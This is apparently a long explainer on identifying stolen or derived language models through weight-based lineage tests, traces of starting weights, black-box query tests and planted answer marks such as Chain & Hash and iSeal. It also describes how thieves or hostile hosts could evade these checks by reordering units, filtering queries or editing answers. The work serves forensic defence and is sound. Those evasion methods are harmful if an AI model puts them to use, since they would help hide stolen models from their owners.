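| Change to the model | REEF | CREF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
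| Pruning | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Quantisation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Merging | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated pairs | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

AttnDiff's scores changed least. TrFP had the lowest scores after merging, probably because a merged model's path is a compromise between its parents' paths, but all of TrFP's scores were far above its average for unrelated pairs. REEF gave the pruned copies of Llama 2 a lower average score than it gave unrelated models. Its developers had reported scores of at least 0.93 for the same six pruned models, but Tang and colleagues, using the same settings, got scores as low as 0.42.

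TrFP is a white-box test because it needs the suspect model's internal vectors. The owner must also keep the probes secret, because anyone who knew them could train the model to score low. The choice of probe set seems to matter less for TrFP than for REEF. Tang and colleagues tried five sets with one reference model, and that model's instruction-tuned version always scored well above the unrelated models. Scores were unstable with 10 to 20 probes and changed little beyond 100 to 200.

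The largest model in the 56-model test had about 14 billion weights, and all seven families were text models. Tang and colleagues say that TrFP's robustness on other architectures needs more study. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that white-box fingerprints designed for language models were much worse at identifying models that also handle other inputs, such as images.

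## Putting an error rate on a match

A similarity score is only useful as evidence if the examiner knows what scores independent models get. CodeLlama's direct similarity to its parent, Llama 2, just passed Tang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a higher similarity, 0.69, but counted it as a miss because their threshold was 0.8. An examiner can't tell from either threshold how often an independent model would pass it.

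Some scores rank an independent model as a closer match than a derived one. When Zhu and colleagues measured how far apart models' next-token probabilities are, CodeLlama was further from Llama 2 than the first LLaMA model was, even though CodeLlama was built from Llama 2 and the first LLaMA was trained independently.

They therefore replaced the threshold with a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the examiner tries to refute, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true. Models that learned from the same text can still satisfy the null hypothesis.

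### Reordered copies as a yardstick

To get a p-value, the examiner needs to know how similar the suspect model would be to the original by chance. The examiner could find out by retraining the original from many new random starts, but that would take an enormous amount of compute. Zhu and colleagues found a substitute that takes much less.

1. The examiner measures the distance between the original's weights and the suspect's.
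2. The examiner makes 99 equivalent copies of the original, each with its units in a new random order.
3. The examiner measures the distance from each copy to the suspect.
4. The examiner counts the copies that are closer to the suspect than the original is, adds one and divides by 100.

If no copy is closer, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, the smallest possible value with 99 copies. If 74 copies are closer, it is 0.75. Zhu and colleagues got 0.75 when they compared Llama 2 with Amber, an independent model, and 0.01 with CodeLlama. Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between weights as unreliable because some derived models were further from their parents than independent models were, but this test compares each distance with the distances for the reordered copies.

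The p-value is exact because the order of the original's units is arbitrary. Before training, every hidden unit gets its starting weights from the same random distribution. The usual training methods then treat all units alike, regardless of position. If the units had started in a different order, the same training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. All 100 versions were therefore equally likely to be the original. If the suspect is independent, each version has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest to it.

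This reasoning doesn't depend on how the suspect model was trained, so the owner doesn't have to trust its developer. It does require the owner's training to treat all units alike. A method that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would violate this requirement. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, needs a more general proof, which Zhu and colleagues also provide.

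The test's power comes from the number of hidden units. In the network with two hidden units, light training changed the weights from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (2.1, −1, 3, 4.9). The new weights are clearly closer to the original order, with a sum of squared differences of 0.02, compared with 26.22 for the swapped order. But with only two possible orders, an unrelated network would also be closer to the original order half the time. The p-value is therefore 0.5, which is no evidence of a match. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, so a chance match with the right order is practically impossible.

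With 99 copies, though, the examiner can't get a p-value below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take about a million comparisons of billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by pairing each unit of one model with a unit of the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, the same assignment problem that AWM solves for coordinates. If the suspect derives from the original and nobody has reordered its units, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely.

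A rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. For h units, it is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. Suppose the original's five units pair with the suspect's units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

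The examiner repeats this for every block and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. Two blocks with p-values of 0.05 combine to about 0.017. This is higher than 0.05 × 0.05 because many other pairs of p-values have an equally small product. The blocks count as separate evidence because the order of the units in one is unrelated to the order in another.

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B. The models form six families, each descended from a different base model, and make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. All 69 related pairs got a p-value of 0.01 from the 99 copies. When the researchers matched units, the p-values for these pairs were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store accurately.

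Matching units also gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B's p-values with two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, were 0.57 and 0.54.

If an examiner compares a suspect model with 1,000 possible parents, including the real one, and counts every p-value of 0.01 or less as a match, about ten of the other 999 will match by chance. Only about one match in eleven is then correct, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 99% probability of copying. An examiner searching a large catalogue needs much smaller p-values, which is a good reason to match units.

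### Matching each unit twice

Both tests fail if somebody reorders the suspect's units after training. The original is then no more likely to be the closest version than any of its reordered copies, even if the suspect is a perfect copy. The p-values are still valid, because false positives don't become more common, but the tests can no longer detect the link. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a rewritten copy that gave the same output, matching units produced a p-value of 0.52.

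The solution uses two of the feed-forward layer's matrices, G and U, which each have one row per hidden unit. Anyone who reorders the rows of G has to reorder the rows of U in the same way, or the layer will multiply the wrong numbers together.

Zhu and colleagues run the same texts through both models and record the values that G and U produce for every unit. They match the units once using only G's values and again using only U's, then measure how well the two matchings agree. If someone has reordered a model's five units as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, both matchings should recover that order and agree completely, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The examiner doesn't need to know the order in advance. If the models are independent, each matching pairs the units that happen to have the most similar values, so the two matchings should have little in common.

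The table compares the results of matching once and matching twice against Llama 2 7B.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relation | Matching once | Matching twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA | Independent | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| AmberChat | Independent | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derived | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 2, rewritten | Copy | 0.52 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
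| Vicuna 1.5, rewritten | Derived | 0.69 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

OpenLLaMA, which had a CKA score of 95 out of 100 against Llama 2 in Zeng and colleagues' test, correctly appears independent here.

Unlike the exact tests, matching twice has no proven false positive rate. Training could give each unit related rows in G and U, so that the two matchings agree more often than chance even in independent models. Zhu and colleagues could only check for this in practice. Over the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The false positive rate is therefore based on observing these models.

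The claim that the test resists disguise depends on the conjecture that nobody can reorder G without reordering U in the same way and keep the output the same. Zhu and colleagues say they can't list every equivalent rewriting of a model. If the conjecture is wrong, the test could miss a copy.

Zhu and colleagues looked for false positives in a particularly difficult case by training two models with the OLMo architecture and 7 billion weights on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of texts. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, matching twice gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. They count this as no false positives. In four independent tests of unrelated models, the lowest p-value would be 0.03 or less about one time in ten, so the last figure may well be chance. But the values fell at every step, and 18 billion tokens is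 less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on. A longer run would show whether such models become harder to tell apart.

The researchers also simulated a determined thief by replacing Vicuna 1.5's feed-forward layers, one at a time, with new ones trained from random weights to imitate the old layers. The test still linked all 32 replacement layers to Llama 2. The weakest result, about 10⁻²⁶, came from a layer that had not learned to imitate the old one well.

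Strictly speaking, though, nobody had copied the layers that the test matched, because each new layer had its own random start. Close imitation of a layer can apparently recreate its units. A distilled student usually imitates a model much more loosely, by learning from its final answers, but Zhu and colleagues report no test of a student that began from its own random weights.

The same method can show which parts of a model somebody reused. Each of the 28 blocks in Llama-3.2-3B matched a different block of Llama-3.1-8B, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match. Comparing every block of one model with every block of the other takes 896 tests, and at the threshold of 0.0001 we would expect about 0.09 matches by chance. For Llama-3.2-1B, AWM's weakest case, the method matched 13 of 16 blocks.

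### What a clean test record can show

When a test has no proof behind it, researchers have to estimate its false positive rate by counting mistakes on independent pairs. Finding none doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n separate pairs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

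AWM made no mistakes on 90 pairs, but its true error rate could still be about 3.3%. TrFP made none on 672 pairs, so its rate could be about 0.45%. At those rates, an examiner who compared a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would get about 33 false matches with AWM, or four or five with TrFP.

Even these limits are optimistic because the pairs share models. Each of AWM's 20 models appears in nine pairs, so an unusual feature that raised one model's scores could affect all nine. If every pair of models from the same two families gave the same result, TrFP's 672 pairs would count as only 21 independent results, and the upper limit would be 13%. The correct upper limit probably lies between 0.45% and 13%.

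The 141 independent pairs that Zhu and colleagues used come from only six base models, or 15 comparisons between families. That is enough to show that values below 0.05 turn up about as often as they should, but not that a value below one in a million turns up only once in a million independent pairs. An examiner therefore shouldn't read the values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ from matching twice as literal probabilities, although they are far outside anything the researchers saw with independent models.

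Researchers can also be wrong about which pairs are independent. Pythia is a collection of small research models, and three of its versions are documented as having different starting weights from the standard Pythia-160M. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they actually started from the same weights. The files saved before training differ, but the files saved after the first training step contain exactly the same weights as Pythia-160M. A good lineage test would link these models, and researchers who trusted the documentation would count the result as a false positive.

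The evidence came from padding rows, which are unused rows of the embedding matrix. Training shrank these rows but hardly changed their direction. The cosine similarity between each row after the first step and at the end of training was above 0.999999997.

### Traces of the starting weights

Padding rows are an easy case because nothing in training pushes them to change. Tong and colleagues looked for traces of the starting weights in the behaviour of the whole model. They fed random inputs to untrained models and found that each model strongly favoured certain tokens. Which tokens it favoured depended on the random seed used to set its starting weights.

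Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, measured how strong this preference can be. They gave 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model built like GPT-2, with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, a single token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the longest sequences. With another seed, a different token was the top prediction for 6.35%. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely to come first, each would do so about 0.002% of the time. The researchers explain that an untrained transformer pushes the vectors for all inputs towards one random direction, which raises some tokens' scores. The effect depends heavily on the architecture. In a small untrained model built like Llama 2, no token was the top prediction more than 0.09% of the time.

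Training nearly erases these preferences. Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens, and the rank correlation between the trained and untrained models' preferences was about 0.006. In their test, a correlation of that size means that the two models agree on which of two inputs favours a token more in about 50.3% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With thousands of inputs, even a difference this small can be detected. In the version of the paper published the following year, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the traces as "weak in magnitude".

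The researchers trained four models with different seeds on the same texts in the same order. The p-values ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.007 when they compared each trained model with its own starting weights, and from 0.035 to 0.96 when they compared it with another model's starting weights. A threshold of 0.01 therefore classified every pair correctly.

This test is weaker than matching units for finding derived models. The p-value for CodeLlama and Llama 2 was 0.002, not far below the threshold. On a benchmark of 58 public models, the test separated derived from independent models almost perfectly, but so did two older tests on weights, including HuRef. Its p-values are also based on simulated random numbers rather than real unrelated models, so they will be too low if unrelated models tend to respond alike to the same inputs.

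Other experiments suggest that traces of a network's starting weights don't always last. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) found that, in small image-recognition networks, the training method determines whether those weights still affect performance.

Shared starting weights also don't necessarily mean theft. A random-number generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed, and programmers often pick simple seeds. One of the four seeds Tong and colleagues used was 42. Two developers with the same software, architecture and seed could begin from identical weights without seeing each other's files. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis would then be false even though nobody copied anything. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status.

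The order of a model's training texts is another random choice that can leave a trace. Two developers would be less likely to share it by accident, because they would need the same data and the same shuffling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) computes p-values from that order. Five models trained in neither of two Pythia orders got p-values between 0.15 and 0.88, so none was a false positive.

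The most striking claim about starting weights concerns much larger models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026 by a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, concludes that six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group began on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

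The starting values depend on the seed and on how the chip divides the work of generating them, which varies with its number of processor cores. The researchers recovered traces of those values from the published weights and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that reproduced them best. A search that large will find some good matches by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, about eight combinations would score more than 7 standard deviations above the average. Unemployment Labs estimated that the best chance match would score about 8 standard deviations above the average. The best matches for the six models scored between 49 and 1,385.

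The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. By the same formula as before, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. For two of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips. The only alternative they knew of was specially configured AMD hardware. They ruled it out only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the others.

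If the findings are right, traces of the starting weights can survive the full training of a large commercial model. But the traces show which chip generated the starting weights, and a company could have trained the model on other chips. Unemployment Labs also says the findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules.

Two of the report's findings concern lineage, though it isn't a study of stolen models either. Kimi K2.7-Code has weights from the older Hopper generation of chips and a small part that matches Blackwell, so its weights probably come from more than one starting point. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. Both come from Moonshot AI, and Unemployment Labs says only that K3.1-Pro may be a further-trained version of K3.

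## Testing a model that can only be queried

If a thief keeps the model's files private and sells access to the model, the examiner can only send queries and read the answers, like any other customer.

Testing is easier in one respect when the model can only be queried, because rewriting the weights alone can't defeat a test that uses only the model's answers. A functionally equivalent copy gives every possible next token the same probability as the original, apart from rounding. Most services draw each token at random from those probabilities, so the wording varies between attempts, but over many queries the copy and the original give each answer equally often.

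A model that can only be queried is hard to test because its host controls what the examiner sees. The host can fine-tune the model, add hidden instructions to every query or edit the answers before sending them. The host also decides whether customers get the model's probabilities or only its text.

### Similar answers from unrelated models

The simplest black-box test sends the same queries to both models and measures how similar their answers are. Zhu and colleagues did this by comparing next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The table lists eight models by their distance from Llama 2 7B, closest first.

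| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Logarithm of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA | Independent | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derived | −10.87 |
| Amber | Independent | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Derived | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Derived | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Derived | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | −8.38 |

Derived and independent models almost alternate down the list, and the closest of all is independent. No threshold could separate them.

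Zhu and colleagues couldn't turn the divergence into a p-value either. Their exact test on weights compares the original with reordered copies of itself, but every reordered copy gives the same output, so the divergence is the same for all of them. Rewriting a stolen model into an equivalent form therefore can't hide it from a black-box test, but the test also can't use equivalent copies to calculate a p-value.

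Training on similar text makes the problem worse. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues checked a published test that counts how often two models produce the same tokens. Two Pythia models, trained in separate runs on two versions of the same text collection, scored 0.798. One of them scored lower, at 0.771, against a model fine-tuned from it. The test would have given the separately trained pair a p-value of about 0.00001, which is strong evidence of a link that supposedly doesn't exist. The example would be weaker if the two runs had shared starting weights, as some mislabelled Pythia models did.

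### Queries with distinctive answers

An examiner can do better by choosing queries to which the original model responds in an unusual way. The MiniCPM developers used their bamboo slips for this. Other researchers search for such queries automatically. TRAP, a method described in *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds text to a request for a random number and adjusts that text until the original model reliably gives a chosen answer, such as 314. There is no particular reason to expect the same number from an unrelated model.

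*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) classifies TRAP as semi-black-box because its search for distinctive queries needs the original model's weights, although it only needs to query the suspect model. Both the owner and the thief have those weights. Xiong and colleagues object that other people can also find distinctive queries and falsely claim the model as their own. A distinctive answer can therefore link two models without showing who made the original.

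Some tests need neither model's weights. *SetPrint* (2026) alters a set of queries and compares how the two models' answers change. It scored highest among the training-free black-box methods that its developers tested on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models. But those models come from only seven foundation models, so the benchmark contains few independent comparisons.

### Chain & Hash

An owner can train a model in advance to give particular answers to secret questions. Researchers usually call these question-answer pairs fingerprints, but they are watermarks in the sense used here. Such evidence is open to suspicion because anyone could ask a model ten unusual questions, write down the answers and then claim to have planted them.

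*Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) addresses this with Chain & Hash, a method that prevents the owner from choosing the answers. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string.

1. The owner writes ten questions and a numbered list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
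2. For each question, the owner computes the hash of that question together with all ten questions and the whole list of answers.
3. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, and it selects the answer. If the byte is 59, the model has to learn answer 59.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model on the ten pairs. The training also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, so that its other behaviour changes as little as possible.
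5. To claim a suspect model, the owner reveals the questions and the list. Anybody can recompute the ten expected answers and check them against the model's. Two matches are enough.

Someone who invents a claim afterwards can't just record the model's answers, because the hash determines what those answers should have been. They also can't repair one pair at a time, since changing any question changes the expected answers to all ten. The chance that ten invented questions all match is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

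The rule requires only two matches, though, which weakens the protection. If a dishonest claimant chooses questions that the model already answers with phrases from the list, each question has a 1 in 256 chance of matching. About one in 1,500 sets of ten questions would then contain two matches, so a claimant who could keep revising the questions until a set passed wouldn't need many attempts. Russinovich and colleagues call forgery infeasible without fine-tuning, which is true for ten matches but doubtful for two. Requiring more matches would help, and so would making owners deposit their questions with a third party before they release a model.

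The error rates are low if the owner's claim is honest. Unmarked models gave the expected answer less than once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, an unmarked model has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of matching two or more of ten expected answers. If a marked model gives each planted answer 90% of the time, the test will identify it more than 99.99% of the time.

Russinovich and colleagues marked four models of up to 13 billion weights, which then gave the planted answers with probabilities of 94% to 100%. They also tested seven hidden instructions, including one to answer like a pirate. That instruction suppressed the planted answers in every model unless the owner had included varied instructions in the training. With that training, questions made of random tokens still drew the planted answer more than 99% of the time, and questions in ordinary English did so 83% of the time on average.

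Fine-tuning made the answers less reliable but rarely removed them. The researchers calculated how many attempts an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two different matches. For one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the number ranged from 1 to 270 with English questions, depending on the hidden instruction, and never exceeded 2 with random tokens. For a fine-tuned chat version, random tokens required up to 25 attempts, compared with 2 for English questions. In the harshest test, which altered the answers before they reached the owner, two of the ten matches survived, the minimum needed for a claim.

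Two parties may both have planted answers in the same model, for example if one fine-tuned the other's work. Russinovich and colleagues would identify the original developer by checking earlier published versions. The version the second party released should give the original developer's planted answers, and so should versions from before the second party was involved. This doesn't help if nobody published the earlier versions.

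### Probabilities and the order of training

If the service returns probabilities, an owner can look for signs that the model has memorized particular texts. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary passages, such as news stories. They then checked whether a suspect model assigned higher probabilities to those exact passages than to slightly reworded versions. They used a second model, trained on similar passages, to correct for wording that any model would predict easily.

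The test recognised 97% to 100% of the planted passages in four unmodified models, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen passages. Because that 5% is a rate per passage, not per model, the test should flag about 5 of the 100 passages in an unrelated model, far fewer than in a marked one.

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that relies on memorization but doesn't require the owner to plant anything. Models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than those from early in training. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which new writing covers traces of the old. Their test checks whether how well a suspect model has memorized the owner's training texts correlates with the order of those texts in the owner's training run.

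1. The owner draws a random sample of training texts and notes when the original model saw each one.
2. The owner finds out how probable each text is according to the suspect model.
3. The owner divides that probability by the one from an independent reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. The owner computes the rank correlation between the results and the order of training.

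This restores the baseline that a comparison of answers lacks. If the owner shuffled the texts at random, an independent model's outputs can't depend on the order the owner used. The p-values are therefore exact, as in Zhu and colleagues' test with reordered copies.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. A correlation of 0.01 or more over 10,000 texts would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Over a million texts, the same correlation would be ten standard deviations above zero. The choice of reference model also affects the p-value. Testing one Pythia model against its own training order with 20 million tokens of queries gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a closely related Pythia model.

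The researchers tested 41 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three clearest failures were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed an error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model widely used in research. Its developers list it as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test matched it to the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

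The owner can sometimes test a model using only the text it returns, by sending the beginning of a training text and recording whether the model continues it with the right token. For OLMo-7B, three million such queries gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at the May 2025 price of a small OpenAI model. But their calculation involves about 56 million separate requests, which a host would almost certainly notice.

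Sometimes the examiner cannot send queries, for example when the suspect model writes posts for a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore also tested text collected without querying the model. One method searches the text for phrases from the training data and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other repeats the last part of the owner's training with the texts in new orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the collected text a higher probability than the retrained models do. For a very small model, this second method needed only 320 tokens to reach a p-value below 0.001, but it stopped working after the suspect model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% as much data as the original training used.

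Only someone who knows the training order can run these tests. A developer who wants to keep the full order secret could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result. A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on the owner's training run, but not necessarily that somebody copied the weights, because a distilled model also depends on that run. The researchers don't report testing a distilled model.

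### Hosts that try to avoid recognition

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a hostile host could evade ten published black-box schemes, including Chain & Hash, while keeping the model useful. For nine of the ten, at least 94% of the owner's queries failed.

iSeal, which Xiong and colleagues designed for a host who controls the whole service, was not among the ten. It relies on a registration authority and a judge, both of whom the owner has to trust. The authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to generate an encoder, a small network that turns a passage of text into a scrambled form. The owner fine-tunes the model to recover the passage. In a dispute, the judge sends a scrambled passage to the suspect service and measures how closely the answer resembles the original.

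The encoder is separate from the model, so a thief who has the weights still doesn't have the key. The judge accepts an approximate answer, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the damage if the host has edited the answer. The judge uses a new passage for each dispute, so a thief who learns one query and its answer can't use them to prepare for the next case. Because the authority chooses the key and the passages, a claimant can't search for a set that happens to work, as a claimant might with Chain & Hash.

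Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and report a 100% success rate against more than ten attacks. The attacks included several ways of editing answers and attempts to make the model forget a query that had become public. Wrong keys never worked, even when they differed from the right one in a single place. Xiong and colleagues claim only that the mark survives ordinary fine-tuning about as well as an older method's mark.

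In every attack the main paper describes, the judge's query reaches the model. A scrambled passage looks nothing like a customer's question, and the paper doesn't report what happens if the host treats such queries differently. Its proof of secrecy assumes a simplified encoder and a thief who has seen only a limited number of queries. Mistral 7B's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, fell from 64% to 55%, while LLaMA2 13B lost only one point, yet Xiong and colleagues call the loss of performance minimal.

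### How conversation history changes a model's apparent identity

An examiner can also misidentify a model when nobody is trying to deceive them. Asking the model its name does not help. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

Writing style is usually more informative. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports identifying the model behind a conversation with 98% accuracy. Tian trained similar classifiers and found that they became much less reliable when a model continued a conversation that a different model had begun. When DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, the classifier recognised 97% of the time that its replies did not come from Claude Sonnet. The rate fell to 72% when Sonnet had written the first four replies. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from Sonnet's developer,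 it fell from 87% to 54%.

The later model was imitating the style of the earlier replies. When Tian had another model paraphrase those replies, much of the effect disappeared. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the continuation became more like the third model's writing. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences appeared in the earlier conversation, so copied phrases don't explain the effect.

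Conversation history also changes a model's answers when the model has written the whole conversation itself. Tian asked nine models for random numbers and coin flips, which reveal each model's habits. For each model, he set a threshold that 5% of its answers in new conversations would fail. In long conversations, five of the nine failed much more often: Gemma-27B 100% of the time, MiniMax 53%, Haiku 34%, Sonnet 28% and Qwen3-32B 24%. The random digit Gemma chose most often had changed from 3 to 7.

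Tian studied companies that resell access to a well-known model and may secretly substitute a cheaper one. In that setting, a change in the model's habits leads to a false accusation of substitution. In a theft case, the same change could make a real copy look unrelated, while imitation could make an independent model look like a copy. An examiner who includes answers from the owner's model in a query could cause such imitation without realising it.

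Tian's solution is to give both models the same history. The examiner sends the conversation so far to the genuine model four times, then ranks the suspect's reply among the four genuine ones by how typical it is of that model. If the suspect is the same model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five ranks. One reply is weak evidence, but the examiner can combine the results from several turns with Fisher's method. After four turns, the test wrongly rejected the genuine model in 5.6% of conversations and detected 81% of substitutes. It cost about $0.45 per conversation for Sonnet.

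The comparison replies have to be recent, because companies keep changing their services. In an earlier trial, Tian collected them two to four days late and wrongly rejected 3 of 24 genuine conversations. The test also checks only whether a service is running one particular model, not whether its model derives from that one. A stolen model could therefore fail the test if fine-tuning had changed its answers.

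## What disguising a model costs in capability

A thief gains little by hiding a stolen model's origin if doing so makes the model no longer worth using. Exact rewriting leaves the model's function unchanged, so it takes little computing time and loses little, if any, accuracy. Quantisation, pruning and further training change the function, and they either reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

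### Rounding in exact copies

In ideal arithmetic, exact rewriting does not reduce a model's capability. Reordering hidden units only changes the order of the terms in a sum, and a paired change to the query and key matrices cancels when the model multiplies a query by a key. The copy should also run as fast as the original because its matrices have the same shapes, whereas rewritten programs often run a little slower.

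Real computers round their results, though, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, which is enough for two to four significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

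Rescaling causes further errors because it changes the stored weights, and the computer has to round the new values. If it keeps three digits, tripling a weight of 3.34 gives 10.02, which it stores as 10.0. When another part of the model divides by three to compensate, the result is 3.33 instead of 3.34.

Errors this small rarely affect the output, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the predicted token when the two leading candidates have almost the same score. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and got different outputs. Whether a token changed depended mainly on how close the top two candidates' scores were, not on how much error had built up in earlier layers.

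Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect by giving a LLaMA model and copies rewritten to carry copy marks 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, then comparing the most likely next token at each position. The query-key changes altered 0.18% of the predictions, reordering 0.20% and rescaling 0.24%. All three together altered 1.77%, nearly three times the sum of the separate figures, perhaps because the errors from one change carry over into the next. Predictions also change more often later in a text. Rescaling altered 2.5% of the predictions at the last token of 1,024-token passages.

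A model can produce a different token without losing any ability, because when two words are almost equally likely, either will usually do. Fernandez and colleagues argue that the copies are just as useful because the new tokens are still likely ones. That is plausible, but they ran no capability benchmark. The underlying scores can also barely change. When Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, reordered OPT-1.3B, no output score moved by more than 0.0001 on a short test input.

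Small changes can still make a copy's answers look different. Fernandez and colleagues tested predictions on existing text, so one changed prediction didn't affect the next. When a model writes its own text, each token depends on the ones before it, so one change can affect the rest of the answer. If changes occurred independently at a rate of 0.2%, about 40% of 256-token answers would contain at least one, and at 1.77% about 99% would. Different wording therefore doesn't rule out copying, even with random sampling turned off.

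The original doesn't always reproduce its own wording either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of unmodified models in 12 set-ups that differed in graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Answer length and accuracy varied between set-ups in a 16-bit format, but hardly at all in 32 bits. An examiner needs to know how much the original's own outputs vary before attributing a difference to rewriting.

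### Quantisation

Quantisation routinely makes models cheaper to run, and down to 4 bits it usually reduces capability only slightly. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that 4-bit and 8-bit versions needed about a third of the memory for their weights, while accuracy changed much less and sometimes went up.

The damage appears sooner on hard problems. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) applied up to five quantisation methods to three models that reason step by step before answering. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, code and other reasoning, with the range across methods.

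| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 61.2–73.2% | 45.7–67.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 38.1% | 33.5–38.7% | 28.1–36.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.8% | 74.1–77.3% | 64.4–74.7% |

Most of the tests had 100 questions and one had only 30, so differences of a point or two mean little. On three easier tests, no average fell by more than 4.3 points, even at 3 bits.

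The quantised models also often reasoned for longer, which accuracy scores don't measure. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B used 25% to 292% more tokens, depending on the method. Even at 4 bits, it took 292 seconds to finish one test that took 285 seconds at full precision.

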